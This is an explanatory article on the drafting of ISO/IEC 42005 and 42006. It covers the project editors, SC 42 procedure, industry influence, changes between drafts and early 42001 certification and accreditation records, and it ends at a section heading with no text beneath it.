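# Who drafted ISO/IEC 42005 on AI impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42006 on certification bodies

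## The two standards and how ISO and IEC write a standard

In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for both standards, re-appointed Peter Deussen as project editor of ISO/IEC 42005 and Susanne Kuch as project editor of ISO/IEC 42006 (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The resolution lists both editors under Germany.

A project editor maintains the text of a standard, while a larger group of experts decides what goes into it. The editor's job is therefore narrower than an author's, though how much narrower depends on how the standard is developed.

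ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish voluntary international standards. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. The two organisations work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. One of its subcommittees, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), has written the standards on artificial intelligence since 2018. In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 countries as full participants, 26 as observers and more than 800 individual experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The experts in its Working Group 1 (WG 1), which handles foundational standards, drafted both 42005 and 42006.

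### What the two standards are for

Both documents are easiest to understand alongside ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. Among other things, 42001 requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives advice on how to do this. In its catalogue entry for 42005, ISO (2025) addresses the standard to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and advises repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release. ISO/IEC 42006 is for the certification bodies that audit companies against 42001 and issue the certificates. In its entry for 42006, ISO (2025) describes the standard as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. After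 the October 2024 meeting, IEC presented both projects as support for 42001.

ISO/IEC 42005 is described as guidance, which means it consists of recommendations. ISO and IEC standards mark a requirement with "shall" and a recommendation with "should". An auditor can check whether an organisation meets a requirement and record a failure if it doesn't, but an organisation is free to depart from a recommendation. 42005 therefore gives no basis for certification, and a company that advertised itself as "certified to ISO/IEC 42005" would be making an unsupported claim.

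ISO/IEC 42006 does contain requirements, but they apply to certification bodies, so an ordinary company cannot be certified to it either. Of the three standards, 42001 is the only one to which a company can be certified.

### How a certificate gets its weight

Suppose a Hamburg company called Elbrank sells software that ranks job applicants, and a bank in Toronto wants assurance before it buys. Elbrank sets up an AI management system based on 42001. It uses 42005 to work out whom the ranking might harm, such as people with gaps in their employment, and records its findings. Then it hires a certification body, whose auditors read the records, interview staff and compare what they see with 42001. They check that Elbrank assessed the impact of its software, because 42001 requires that, but they do not grade the assessment against 42005. If they are satisfied, the certification body issues a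 certificate.

The bank has never heard of this certification body, which might have sent an auditor who knows office procedures well but nothing about machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this problem. ISO's stated rationale is that auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge and clear rules for their assessments. In Germany, the national accreditation body, DAkkS, checks for both by assessing certification bodies against 17021-1 and, for AI management systems, 42006.

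The bank in Toronto may not know DAkkS either. Accreditation bodies deal with this through an international recognition agreement developed by their worldwide association, the International Accreditation Forum. They evaluate one another, and those that sign accept each other's accreditations as equivalent in the fields the agreement covers. The bank can then rely on a German certificate much as it would on a Canadian one.

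The certificate covers how Elbrank governs its AI. It does not establish that the ranking is fair, and nobody in this chain has tested the ranking software. Certifying an AI product would need a different kind of scheme, under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO notes that such schemes can also use 42006.

### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set out the procedure for writing a standard. The current edition is the 21st (ISO/IEC, 2026). In a May letter to its committees, ISO (2026) said this edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate rulebook that JTC 1 had used until then. Both 42005 and 42006 were published in 2025 under the old rules, so ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024) is the better guide to their last stages. The stages and the general approval thresholds are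 the same in both documents.

A P-member is a national body that participates fully in a committee and must vote. An O-member observes and may comment. Each country has one vote.

| Stage | Document | What moves the project on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item (PWI) | A formal proposal for a new project |
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | Two thirds of the P-members voting are in favour, and at least five of those in favour commit experts (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members) |
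| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the committee chair |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | Two thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) | The same two tests as for the DIS |
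| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC correct remaining errors and publish |

A national body, another committee or one of several other proposers can start a project. The proposer must justify the work and supply a first draft, or at least an outline. In April 2022 SC 42 agreed to put the proposal for 42005 to a ballot, and that autumn it did the same for 42006 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The ballot normally runs for twelve weeks, and a country that votes no must say why or its vote does not count. Five countries must also provide experts, which weeds out projects that many countries want but few would work on.

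Drafting then moves to the working group. National bodies appoint its members, but ISO/IEC specify that these experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the body that appointed them. Experts from some outside organisations with liaison status may also join. In JTC 1, the group usually revises a working draft several times before recommending that it go to the full committee.

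National bodies enter the process at the committee stage, which the rules make the main occasion for technical comments. They have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment it receives. The committee produces successive drafts until there is consensus, which the Directives define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. The committee's leadership judges whether an objection is serious enough to hold up the text. If there is doubt, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can settle it.

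Ordinary committee decisions need only a simple majority. At its October 2024 meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposed standard on the quality of generative AI output over the objections of Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The committee unanimously re-appointed Deussen, Kuch and the other editors.

The DIS goes to all national bodies, including those that belong to neither class of SC 42 member. Under the 2024 rules they had eight weeks to translate it and twelve to vote. The first test counts only P-members' votes, while the second counts all votes. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft passes the first test with 70 percent in favour. If nobody else votes, it fails the second, because 30 percent of all votes are negative. If ten other countries also vote yes, the nine negative votes are only 22.5 percent of the total and the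 draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the committee can register the new text as an FDIS or put a revised DIS to another vote. The FDIS vote lasted eight weeks under the 2024 rules and now lasts six. The technical content is fixed by this point, and further suggestions are held for the next revision.

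JTC 1 committees also set a time limit for each project by choosing a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication, with one possible extension of up to nine months. A project that missed its limit without a decision on what to do next faced automatic cancellation.

### What a project editor may decide

The editor has little formal power. ISO and IEC require the editor to update the document and make it conform to the drafting rules in Part 2 of the Directives, including those on structure and the use of "shall" and "should". The editor must follow the group's editing instructions and set aside any national position. "Germany" next to the names of Deussen and Kuch therefore identifies the country they are listed for and is not evidence that Germany controlled the text.

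This definition probably understates what an editor did in SC 42 before October 2026. Elsewhere in ISO, a project leader manages each project, and ISO describes the editor as a new, optional helper who lets the leader concentrate on technical content. JTC 1 had no project leaders. Under the rules ISO/IEC issued in 2024, a convenor led the working group and every project had an editor, whom the proposer was supposed to nominate at the outset. The *ISO Secretariat Training Course* (2016), an older set of slides, treats leaders and editors as one role and calls them "the driving force behind a project". It says they maintain successive drafts, consult experts and recommend what to do with comments.

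In a hypothetical comment on 42005, a national body asks for a passage on consulting the people an AI system affects. The editor can recommend accepting it, propose wording and find the right place for it, but the working group decides whether to include it. The editor can argue against the passage like any other expert, but cannot leave it out once the group has agreed to it. The editor also cannot declare that consensus exists, widen the standard's scope or vote in the ballots. Widening the scope takes a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and only national bodies can vote in the ballots.

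Still, whoever writes the first version of a compromise has some influence over the final text, and a group with a long list of comments will probably accept many of the editor's suggestions unchanged. One would have to examine the drafts of 42005 and 42006 to learn how much this happened, because the title of editor does not establish it.

### Why the published standards name no authors

ISO's catalogue entries for the two standards list the committee, edition, date and price (181 Swiss francs for 42005 and 159 for 42006). They name no individuals, and published ISO standards have no byline. The most likely explanation is the drafting procedure. Experts from many countries contribute text, national bodies comment and vote on it, and ISO/IEC hold the copyright in every draft and in the finished document. A name on the cover would suggest that one person is responsible for the content, but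 the rules give nobody that responsibility.

A reader who buys the standard therefore learns which committee wrote it but little about the people involved. Their names have to come from the committee's resolutions, its lists of officers, and what the experts and their employers have published about their part in the work.

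## What committee records show about the editors and leaders

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed Resolution 377 at its plenary in Versailles on 11 October 2024, re-appointing editors or co-editors for 27 projects, Deussen and Kuch among them. Both must therefore have taken the job earlier, but the resolutions that first appointed them do not seem to be publicly available. Deussen's *Overview & major standardization achievements of the International Standardization Committee* (2022), a set of slides dated 28 November 2022, is probably the earliest document to name them both. It lists Deussen as editor of 42005, then a working draft, and Kuch as editor of 42006, which national bodies were still considering as a new project.

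Kuch was therefore listed as editor before the project had formal approval. That fits the committee's later practice. At both of its 2024 plenaries, in every resolution to request a ballot on a new project, the committee also backed the candidate for editor named on the proposal form. If SC 42 worked the same way in 2022, the original proposals for 42005 and 42006 would have included the two names.

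Resolution 377 lists no co-editor for either standard. It does list co-editors for two other projects, Raghavendra Bhat (India) for the verification of AI systems and Takeshi Imai (Japan) for AI in health informatics, so 42005 and 42006 probably had none at that point. The committee made no appointment for either text in Seoul six months earlier, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Someone may still have shared the editing in 2022 or 2023.

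### Peter Deussen and Susanne Kuch

Deussen worked for Microsoft as National Standards Officer for Germany in its Corporate Standards Group, according to his slides for an ISO and IEC workshop on 30 November 2022, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022). He also co-chaired the German mirror committee, which follows the work of SC 42 and of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. He represented JTC 21 in SC 42, and SC 42 in the JTC 1 committee on information security.

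Before moving on to 42005, Deussen edited ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing the risks that AI poses to an organisation. In his 2022 slides, he described a gap between 23894 and the management system standard, 42001. Although 42001 required an impact assessment and listed things to consider, and 23894 covered privacy, safety and fairness as part of an organisation's own risks, neither explained how to carry out the assessment. He presented 42005 as the document that would fill the gap.

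He was still speaking publicly about impact assessment in June 2024. The programme of ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 03 and 04 June* lists him as a speaker on the subject with Riccardo Mariani, a vice president at the chip company NVIDIA, who leads SC 42's joint group on functional safety.

There is less public information about Kuch. Her employer, DAkkS, describes her as a consultant for digitisation policy in quality infrastructure, the system of standards, testing, certification and accreditation. She also manages the project to write ISO/IEC 42007, a planned guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems. This continues her work on 42006, although the new project has a joint working group with CASCO, the ISO committee on conformity assessment.

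DAkkS says it was involved in drawing up 42006, but doesn't mention that Kuch edited it. It also describes its experts' committee work as its own effort to keep assessment systems up to date. ISO and IEC, by contrast, treat working group members as individuals acting in a personal capacity. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an expert may exercise personal judgement during hours that an employer pays for. But the personal capacity rule sets out how experts should behave, and it doesn't remove the employer's interest in the result.

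### The chair and the convenors

Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since JTC 1 created it. Heather Benko of ANSI, the US national body, is the committee manager. Both still held these positions in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The manager's work is administrative. In the 2024 resolutions, the committee asks Benko to launch ballots, issue calls for experts and forward proposals to other parts of ISO.

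A separate officer, the convenor of WG 1, was responsible for running the meetings in which experts went through the drafts of 42005 and 42006. The convenor changed shortly before the standards were published. At its Versailles meeting, the committee thanked Paul Cotton for leading the group "from its inception through 2024" and appointed Marta Janczarski for 2025 to 2027. An older list of ISO/IEC JTC 1 officers places Cotton under the Standards Council of Canada, and Janczarski is listed under Ireland's national body, NSAI.

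Cotton's term covered almost all the drafting of 42005. The project register Genorma shows that 42005 was registered for final approval on 18 October 2024, a week after the Versailles meeting. The title page of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is dated 26 January 2025. Janczarski had taken over as convenor by then and held the role through the last steps before publication in May. The rules allow little technical change during those steps.

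Cotton was also convenor when work on 42006 began and in 2024, while experts worked through national comments on it. Janczarski led WG 1 for the six months before the standard came out in July 2025.

She was already the editor of 42001 in November 2022. Between them, Deussen, Kuch and Janczarski edited three of the main texts on managing and certifying AI, plus the risk guidance. Having a small group with overlapping jobs makes it easier to keep related standards consistent, but people may challenge the group's shared assumptions less than the size of the committee would suggest.

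### Which countries took part

SC 42 has more than 800 experts, but they are spread over a dozen working groups with dozens of active projects, so the total is a poor guide to how many people worked on these two texts. About 250 people attend a plenary, half of them online. The committee grew from 35 full members in November 2022 to 49 in September 2025.

Germany's part is clearest because both editors are listed under it. DIN's *Information technology*, the German project page for 42005, lists "Foundational standards and conformity" as the responsible national group and 9 August 2022 as the project's start date. The United States supplied the chair and the secretariat, but the only American among the editors in Resolution 377 is Stephen Kwan, who had two projects on data and beneficial AI.

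The best records of work inside a national body come from India, where the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) puts its mirror committee's papers online. An undated version of its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* links four members of WG 1 to the two standards. Gargi Keeni, registered in a personal capacity, had said she intended to contribute to both. Mihir Kulkarni and Soma Dhavala of Wadhwani AI, a non-profit institute, had said they intended to contribute to 42005. BIS noted that none of the three had responded since. The list records actual work only for Kshitij Bathla, a BIS official, in the comment resolution meetings on 42006, where experts go through national bodies' comments one by one.

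In a later version of the list, which set a deadline of 16 August 2024 for replies, Keeni had asked to work on a different project, and the Bureau of Indian Standards had marked Dhavala for removal because he had left the institute. Another volunteer, Sundar Narayanan, had first asked to work on the draft of 42005 but is listed under two other standards in the later version. So one of the five people who stated an interest can be tied to a drafting activity, though the others may have sent comments that aren't recorded in the list. Still, this suggests that the figure of 800 experts overstates how many people worked on the drafts, because registering takes little effort and reading several drafts of a standard takes many hours.

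The Indian committee seems to have known about the problem. According to minutes from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), it decided in May 2024 to remove registered experts who did not take part or report back.

There is much less evidence for other countries. The 2024 resolutions name many British, Canadian and Australian experts, but for other work. Adam Leon Smith (United Kingdom) edited a standard on AI system logging, Olivier Blais (Canada) one on quality models, and Harm Ellens (Australia) a report on environmental sustainability. Canada also had experience relevant to 42006. Jacquelyn MacCoon of the Standards Council of Canada was on the team that ran an early trial of assessing organisations against 42001. Her workshop biography says the trial would inform future requirements, but does not mention 42006.

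Even a complete list of participants would not show who wrote a given clause. The Indian minutes, for example, record that the committee decided to vote against a proposed document on the efficiency of machine learning training, and that three people agreed to write the required comments. One was the committee's chair, from IIT Bombay, and another worked for Intel. Once submitted, the comments counted as India's. A working group may then accept a comment, reword it or merge it with one from another country, and the published standard does not show where the comment came from.

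### Do the editors' employers matter?

Deussen, a Microsoft employee, edited the guidance on how companies should assess the harm their AI might do. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has reason to prefer guidance that is flexible and cheap to follow. Deussen's other role is also a concern, because an editor must set national positions aside, yet he was co-chair of the mirror committee that helps form Germany's position.

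Microsoft had other representatives too. The biographies that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published for the June 2024 workshop identify John Calhoon of Microsoft as head of the US delegation to SC 42. They also include Kimberly Lucy, who helps draft international AI standards as part of her work at Microsoft. Both belonged to the Corporate Standards Group, which Deussen listed as his department in 2022. Microsoft therefore had staff in senior positions in two national delegations, and one of those employees was editing the text.

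Industry was well represented in India's delegation too. *Thirty Sixth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the agenda for a May 2024 meeting, lists 14 delegates to the Seoul plenary. Eight worked for companies: four for Tata Consultancy Services, two for Infosys and one each for Intel and ABB. Three came from universities, one came from BIS, and two attended in a personal capacity. None represented a consumer group or a trade union. One delegation proves little about the other 48 full members, but the reason for the imbalance probably applies elsewhere. Standards work takes years of meetings, and a company with a standards department can spare staff more easily than a charity can.

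SC 42 has acknowledged part of this. Its 2025 business plan lists a challenge from the previous year, the need to engage consumer and societal interests, as resolved. As evidence, SC 42 cites a project proposed by the OECD, a plan of work with the World Economic Forum, and a 15 percent rise in the number of participating countries, a third of which are developing nations. These are real gains in breadth, but none of the participants cited is a consumer organisation. SC 42 also concedes in the plan that widening the range of stakeholders is not a one-time task.

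The committee's defenders can point out that Deussen's wording had to pass through consensus rules and national votes before publication. There is evidence that these checks have some force. The United States supplies the chair, the secretariat and a delegation head from Microsoft, yet when it objected at Versailles to four requests for ballots on new projects, once alone, all four went ahead.

Disagreement can also delay a text. Deussen recalled that WG 1 had argued for four years over the definition of artificial intelligence in an earlier standard and was still disputing it "up to the last minute". The experts never agreed on how to define AI as a property or capability of a system, so they settled for defining it as a field of research and development. The length of the dispute suggests that the editor could not simply impose a wording.

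The drafting was partly open to outsiders. DIN sold two late drafts of 42005, and India's mirror committee let individuals attend as invitees, which is how Narayanan came to ask for work on it. In Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 also gave national bodies at least four weeks to respond to issues that a comment meeting had not reached. An outsider could take part, but only by finding the right national committee and having the time to follow it. The early working drafts, where an editor has the most freedom, circulated among the experts.

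These replies address domination by a country better than influence by a company. One vote per country stops the United States or Germany from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't protect against a firm whose employees help shape the positions of several countries. In India, the experts who advised on the national vote included Intel employees, and at the same May meeting the committee admitted Google India as an invitee, with full membership to depend on its contributions. None of this breaks the rules, which allow for industry expertise, and the standards would be worse without that expertise. The lists of officers and experts don't show whether Microsoft weakened 42005. Showing that it did would require finding a stronger provision in a draft, tracing its removal to a comment and connecting that comment to the company.

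Kuch's employer, DAkkS, checks certification bodies, so she was helping to write rules that it would apply to them. An accreditation body has good reason to want requirements that are clear and easy to verify, and buyers who rely on certificates mostly want the same. Certification bodies must train auditors and document their competence, so they have the most reason to ask whether 42006 requires more than a sound audit needs. They could have raised this through their own national bodies.

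## What the drafts and published texts show about the drafting

Checking whether drafting weakened a provision requires knowing which drafts existed and when. No single register covers either project from start to finish, so the dates have to come from several catalogues, the drafts' title pages and Deussen's slides.

### How long the two projects took

The register entry for ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives a due date exactly three years after DIN's start date of 9 August 2022, so SC 42 evidently chose the 36-month track. ISO/IEC published the standard on 28 May 2025, about ten weeks early.

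The start of 42006 is harder to date, but the project probably began in the winter of 2022–23. On 28 November 2022, Deussen listed it as in a combined ballot on the proposal and consultation on the committee draft. Such ballots normally last twelve weeks, so this one should have closed by 20 February 2023 at the latest.

To combine the two steps in one ballot, SC 42 needed a text already complete enough for national bodies to comment on. Whoever wrote that text, whether Kuch alone or with others, probably did much of the work before the project formally existed. By contrast, 42005 was still a working draft in WG 1 more than three months after its project started.

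GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical documents, dates the DIS of 42006, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2023), to 25 October 2023. DIN Media, which sold the draft in Germany, also dates it to October 2023. Genorma lists 17 October 2024 as the date ISO/IEC approved the DIS for registration as an FDIS.

| Step | 42005 | 42006 |
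|---|---|---|
| SC 42 agrees to ballot the proposal | April 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
| Project starts | 9 August 2022 | Winter 2022–23 (estimate) |
| DIS | February 2024 | October 2023 |
| Registration for final approval | 18 October 2024 | 17 October 2024 |
| FDIS vote | 19 February to 16 April 2025 | 19 February to 16 April 2025 |
| Publication | 28 May 2025 | 7 July 2025 |

ISO/IEC 42006 reached the DIS stage four months before ISO/IEC 42005, but was no longer ahead by October 2024. Comments on 42006 may have taken longer to resolve, or the committee may have wanted the two texts to go to the final vote together. In total, 42006 took between 28 and 32 months, which would be on time for a 36-month project but late for a 24-month one, unless SC 42 had granted an extension.

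The registers give no vote counts. ISO/IEC moved 42005 to publication on 17 April 2025, the day after voting closed, and did the same with 42006. Both drafts therefore passed, though up to a quarter of the votes counted could have been negative.

Neither text skipped the FDIS stage, so WG 1 probably changed the technical content of both after national bodies had voted and commented on the DIS. If so, the DIS is the most useful draft to compare with the published text.

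Two committee papers in the Bureau of Indian Standards' files for May 2024, N 1765 on 42005 and N 1766 on 42006, are forms for requesting that a document be identified as a "horizontal deliverable", meaning one that is relevant to many committees or sectors. They are not drafts or comments. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 approved 13 such forms in a single resolution in Seoul. The resolution shows that SC 42 wanted other committees to build on both standards, but it has no bearing on their wording.

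### What 42005 advises

The first half of 42005 covers how to run an impact assessment, and the second half covers what to write down. In the Elbrank example, the company has so far sold its applicant-ranking software only to German employers filling office jobs. A Canadian logistics firm now wants to use it to hire warehouse staff.

In the final draft, ISO and IEC advise a company to consider a new assessment when a system's intended use, users, data or performance changes, or when the laws that apply to it or the places where it operates change. The company should finish the assessment before making the change. Elbrank is about to enter a new country and a new sector, so it should assess the software before the Canadian launch.

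A company can screen its systems with a shorter questionnaire and do the full assessment only for those it considers high-risk, provided it documents what "high-risk" means and what triggers an assessment. This saves work on products such as a spelling checker, but it also lets the company decide which of its products get a full assessment.

Next, Elbrank decides whether to assess the whole product or only the part that has changed, and assigns named people to find resources, consult interested parties and arrange approval. ISO/IEC's examples of whom to consult are mostly the company's own departments, such as research, sales, security and legal. The list also includes labour representatives but not job applicants, although applicants would fit under its closing phrase, "other relevant interested parties".

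Elbrank also sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. A sensitive use, such as ranking applicants, can have a significant adverse impact on people or society. A restricted use is limited by law, company policy or contract. For example, automatic rejection is a restricted use if Elbrank's contracts forbid customers to reject applicants without human review. Elbrank then carries out the assessment, analyses and records the results, has them approved and keeps them under review.

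The contents list of the published standard (ISO/IEC put a preview online) shows what the record should cover. Elbrank's might begin like this:

| Heading | Elbrank's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and uses | Ranks applicants for a recruiter to review; not designed to reject anyone |
| Data | Ten years of German hiring decisions, few of them for warehouse jobs |
| Algorithms and models | Own ranking model, plus a bought-in language model that reads CVs |
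| Deployment environment | Ontario and Quebec, in English and French |
| Affected parties | Applicants directly; also recruiters and unions |
| Benefits and harms | Faster shortlists; people who took time off to care for relatives rank lower |
| Failures and misuse | Software misreads foreign qualifications; recruiters look only at the top ten names |
| Measures | Remove career gaps from the input and compare the rankings |

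The definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is narrower than it looks, because it covers only misuse that results from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. ISO/IEC took it from a guide to product safety, replacing the word for a product with "an AI system". It fits a recruiter who ignores everyone below tenth place. But an applicant who hides keywords in a CV to fool the software is not obviously an intended user, so a company that followed the definition closely could leave this case out. Elbrank would do better to include it anyway, perhaps as an unintended use.

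The five annexes that follow are informative, meaning they contain no requirements. Annex A links the assessment to 42001 and Annex B links it to the risk guidance in 23894. Annex C classifies harms and benefits, Annex D helps coordinate the work with other assessments, such as those on privacy or human rights, and Annex E is an example template. A company short of time will probably start from the template, so the template's headings may influence practice more than the main text does.

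### What 42006 adds to the general rules

NABCB, India's accreditation body for certification bodies, has a checklist dated April 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. It shows many of the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 beside those of ISO/IEC 17021-1, so it is easy to see what 42006 adds.

Under 17021-1, a certification body sets its own competence criteria for auditors, but 42006 sets minimums. An auditor needs education or training equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least a year related to AI systems. The clause does not make clear whether that year can count toward the four. The auditor also needs 24 hours of training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

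ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team leader to have gained experience under someone who has already carried out three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, and few such people can have existed in 2025. It therefore also accepts three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, for up to two years after the year of publication, apparently until the end of 2027. Until then, an experienced security auditor can lead an AI audit with only a year of work related to AI.

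No auditor needs all of the required knowledge, because the team can share some of it. Together, the team's members must understand risk management, bias, data quality and impact assessment, and the clause lists 42005 among the relevant documents. This links the two standards in practice, because auditors are supposed to know what 42005 recommends, even though they do not grade impact assessments against it.

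The general standard's impartiality rules already bar certification bodies from offering management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that a body may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, nor act as a client's external data protection officer. Its staff may teach public courses on AI management systems if they use only generic, publicly available information. If Elbrank's certification body ran a private course at Elbrank's offices, that exception would not apply. The body also may not carry out Elbrank's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections".

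ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows a certification body to outsource some of its work under conditions, but 42006 prohibits this for 42001 certification. A body can still hire individual auditors on contract, because 17021-1 does not count that as outsourcing.

Before the audit, the certification body must also ask the client to identify any records it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body concludes that it cannot audit adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants suitable access.

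ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists factors to consider when setting audit time and leaves the calculation to the certification body. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets out a method that certification bodies must use. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, reproduces some of the figures. Suppose Elbrank has 24 people working full-time on its AI and 12 who spend half their time on it. Part-time work counts by the hour, so the headcount is 24 + 6 = 30, which falls in the 26 to 45 band. As an "AI producer", a company that designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products, Elbrank needs 8.5 auditor days. If it also uses the software to hire its own staff, it has more than one role and needs 11.5 days.

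These are starting figures. Ireland's NSAI, which also certifies companies, says it adjusts the base time to suit the organisation and its AI systems. Two auditors may split the days but not reduce the total.

A client's role can affect audit time as much as its size does. Elbrank, with several roles and 30 people, needs almost as much time as a producer with 100 people, for which Sensiba gives 12 days. A client that wants a cheaper audit therefore has a reason to claim only one role. 42006 partly guards against this by requiring the audit programme to identify the client's role or roles.

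ISO/IEC 42006 does not make clear whether the time of technical experts, who advise auditors but do not audit, counts towards the required audit duration. Under 17021-1 it does not count, but according to 42006, the times in Annex A relate to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". If an expert's day counts, a team could meet the total with fewer days of actual auditing. The general rule probably still applies, since 42006 is meant to supplement 17021-1, but the drafters could have said so.

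Every management system certificate must identify the client, the standard, the scope and the dates. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires a signature, the version of the "statement of applicability" on which the certificate is based (the client's record of which controls in ISO/IEC 42001 it applies), and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The certificate therefore does not allow Elbrank to put a mark on the ranking software.

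### What changed between drafts

Deussen's outline of 42005 from November 2022 had most of the final headings. The section on measures to address harms and benefits was empty, and he listed only the two annexes on 42001 and 23894. The classification of harms, the guide to coordinating assessments and the template seem to have come later. His example of a threshold was "prohibited uses", which became "restricted uses". The change probably broadened the term, since the final definition covers limits set by contract and company policy as well as by law.

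Another change looks more like a weakening. The final draft of 42005 is a redline, a copy with the edits marked, in which ISO/IEC left an older contents list. One heading in that list is "Actual and potential impacts", much as it was in Deussen's outline. In the final version, it is "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". A potential impact is anything that might happen, but under the new heading a company could feel justified in leaving out an unforeseeable one. This change would be the best candidate for a critic seeking an example of Microsoft's influence.

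This is weak evidence, though. The template in the older list already had a heading for "reasonably foreseeable" benefits and harms, so someone may simply have fixed an inconsistency in the draft. It is also hard to see how anyone could document an impact that nobody could have foreseen.

Catalogues can be an unreliable guide to when a draft changed, as the scope of 42005 suggests. In early 2025 the register entry still referred to a system's "intended and foreseeable applications", while the published text has only "foreseeable applications". Deussen's slide from 2022 already has the shorter wording, so "intended and" had probably been cut by then, leaving the register more than two years out of date.

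The same thing may explain why two catalogues give different scopes for the same DIS of 42006. In Genorma's version, the document "ensures the comparability and reproducibility of certificates". GlobalSpec gives the more modest published version, in which the requirements "support the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability". Genorma's version covers organisations that develop or use AI systems, and the published scope adds those that provide them. Genorma's text is probably left over from the proposal, although only the DIS could confirm this.

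Even if the change is real, it may not reflect a dispute. The older scope ends with the statement that any body certifying AI management systems "shall" demonstrate the requirements. ISO and IEC's drafting rules don't allow requirements in a scope clause, so an editor would have had to remove that sentence even if no one objected to it.

The redline of 42006 also has an old contents list. It ends on page 29, which matches the length DIN Media gives for the DIS, so it probably belongs to that draft. In it, the certificate template was normative, meaning certification bodies would have had to follow it, but in the published standard the template is only an example. The worked examples of audit time grew from one page to nine.

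These changes probably date from between the DIS and the end of January 2025, when WG 1 was working through national comments. It is unclear who asked for them. Certification bodies would have welcomed the freedom to design their own certificates, but an accreditation body might also have seen no point in checking the layout. More examples help auditors, their clients and the people who check the auditors, so any of these groups might have wanted them. The marked edits in the body of the redline don't help identify the source, because they mostly correct grammar and cross-references.

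The committee's comment tables would narrow the search to a national body, though not to the person or employer behind the comment.

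## What accreditation and certificate records show about the market

Companies were buying ISO/IEC 42001 certificates well before ISO and IEC finished ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for the bodies that issue them. In November 2024, eight months before 42006 was published, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited certificate, which it describes as the first for a major cloud provider. The certificate covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS had its first surveillance audit, a periodic check that a certificate holder still meets the standard, and the audit produced no findings.

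In 2024 an accreditation body could check certifiers against 17021-1 and, if it chose, the DIS of 42006. The Standards Council of Canada used the draft after running the early trial that MacCoon worked on. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes the trial's two tracks. In one, the council tested assessing an organisation's management system against a draft of 42001. In the other, it tested reviewing individual AI products and services along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard. Sartoretto, who works for the council, reports that the trial showed organisations need an inventory of their AI systems, a record of where their data came from, and controls on models supplied by other companies. Elbrank would have to account for its bought-in language model as well as its own ranking model.

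The council then accredited its first certifier for 42001, MHM Advisory, while 42006 was still a draft. Elias Rafoul, a council vice-president, said the trial had produced enough evidence to start accrediting without the final text. By September 2025 MHM was moving to the published version, and new applicants had to meet it from the start.

Some certifiers started selling certification before they had all their accreditations. DQS, a certification body based in Frankfurt, began offering 42001 certification worldwide in April 2025 (DQS, 2025). It announced accreditation from ANAB, the US accreditation board, ten months later, on 26 February 2026 (DQS, 2026). Another accreditation body may have covered DQS in the meantime, but the gap is a reason for buyers to check who accredited a certifier, and when.

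### BSI's case for 42006

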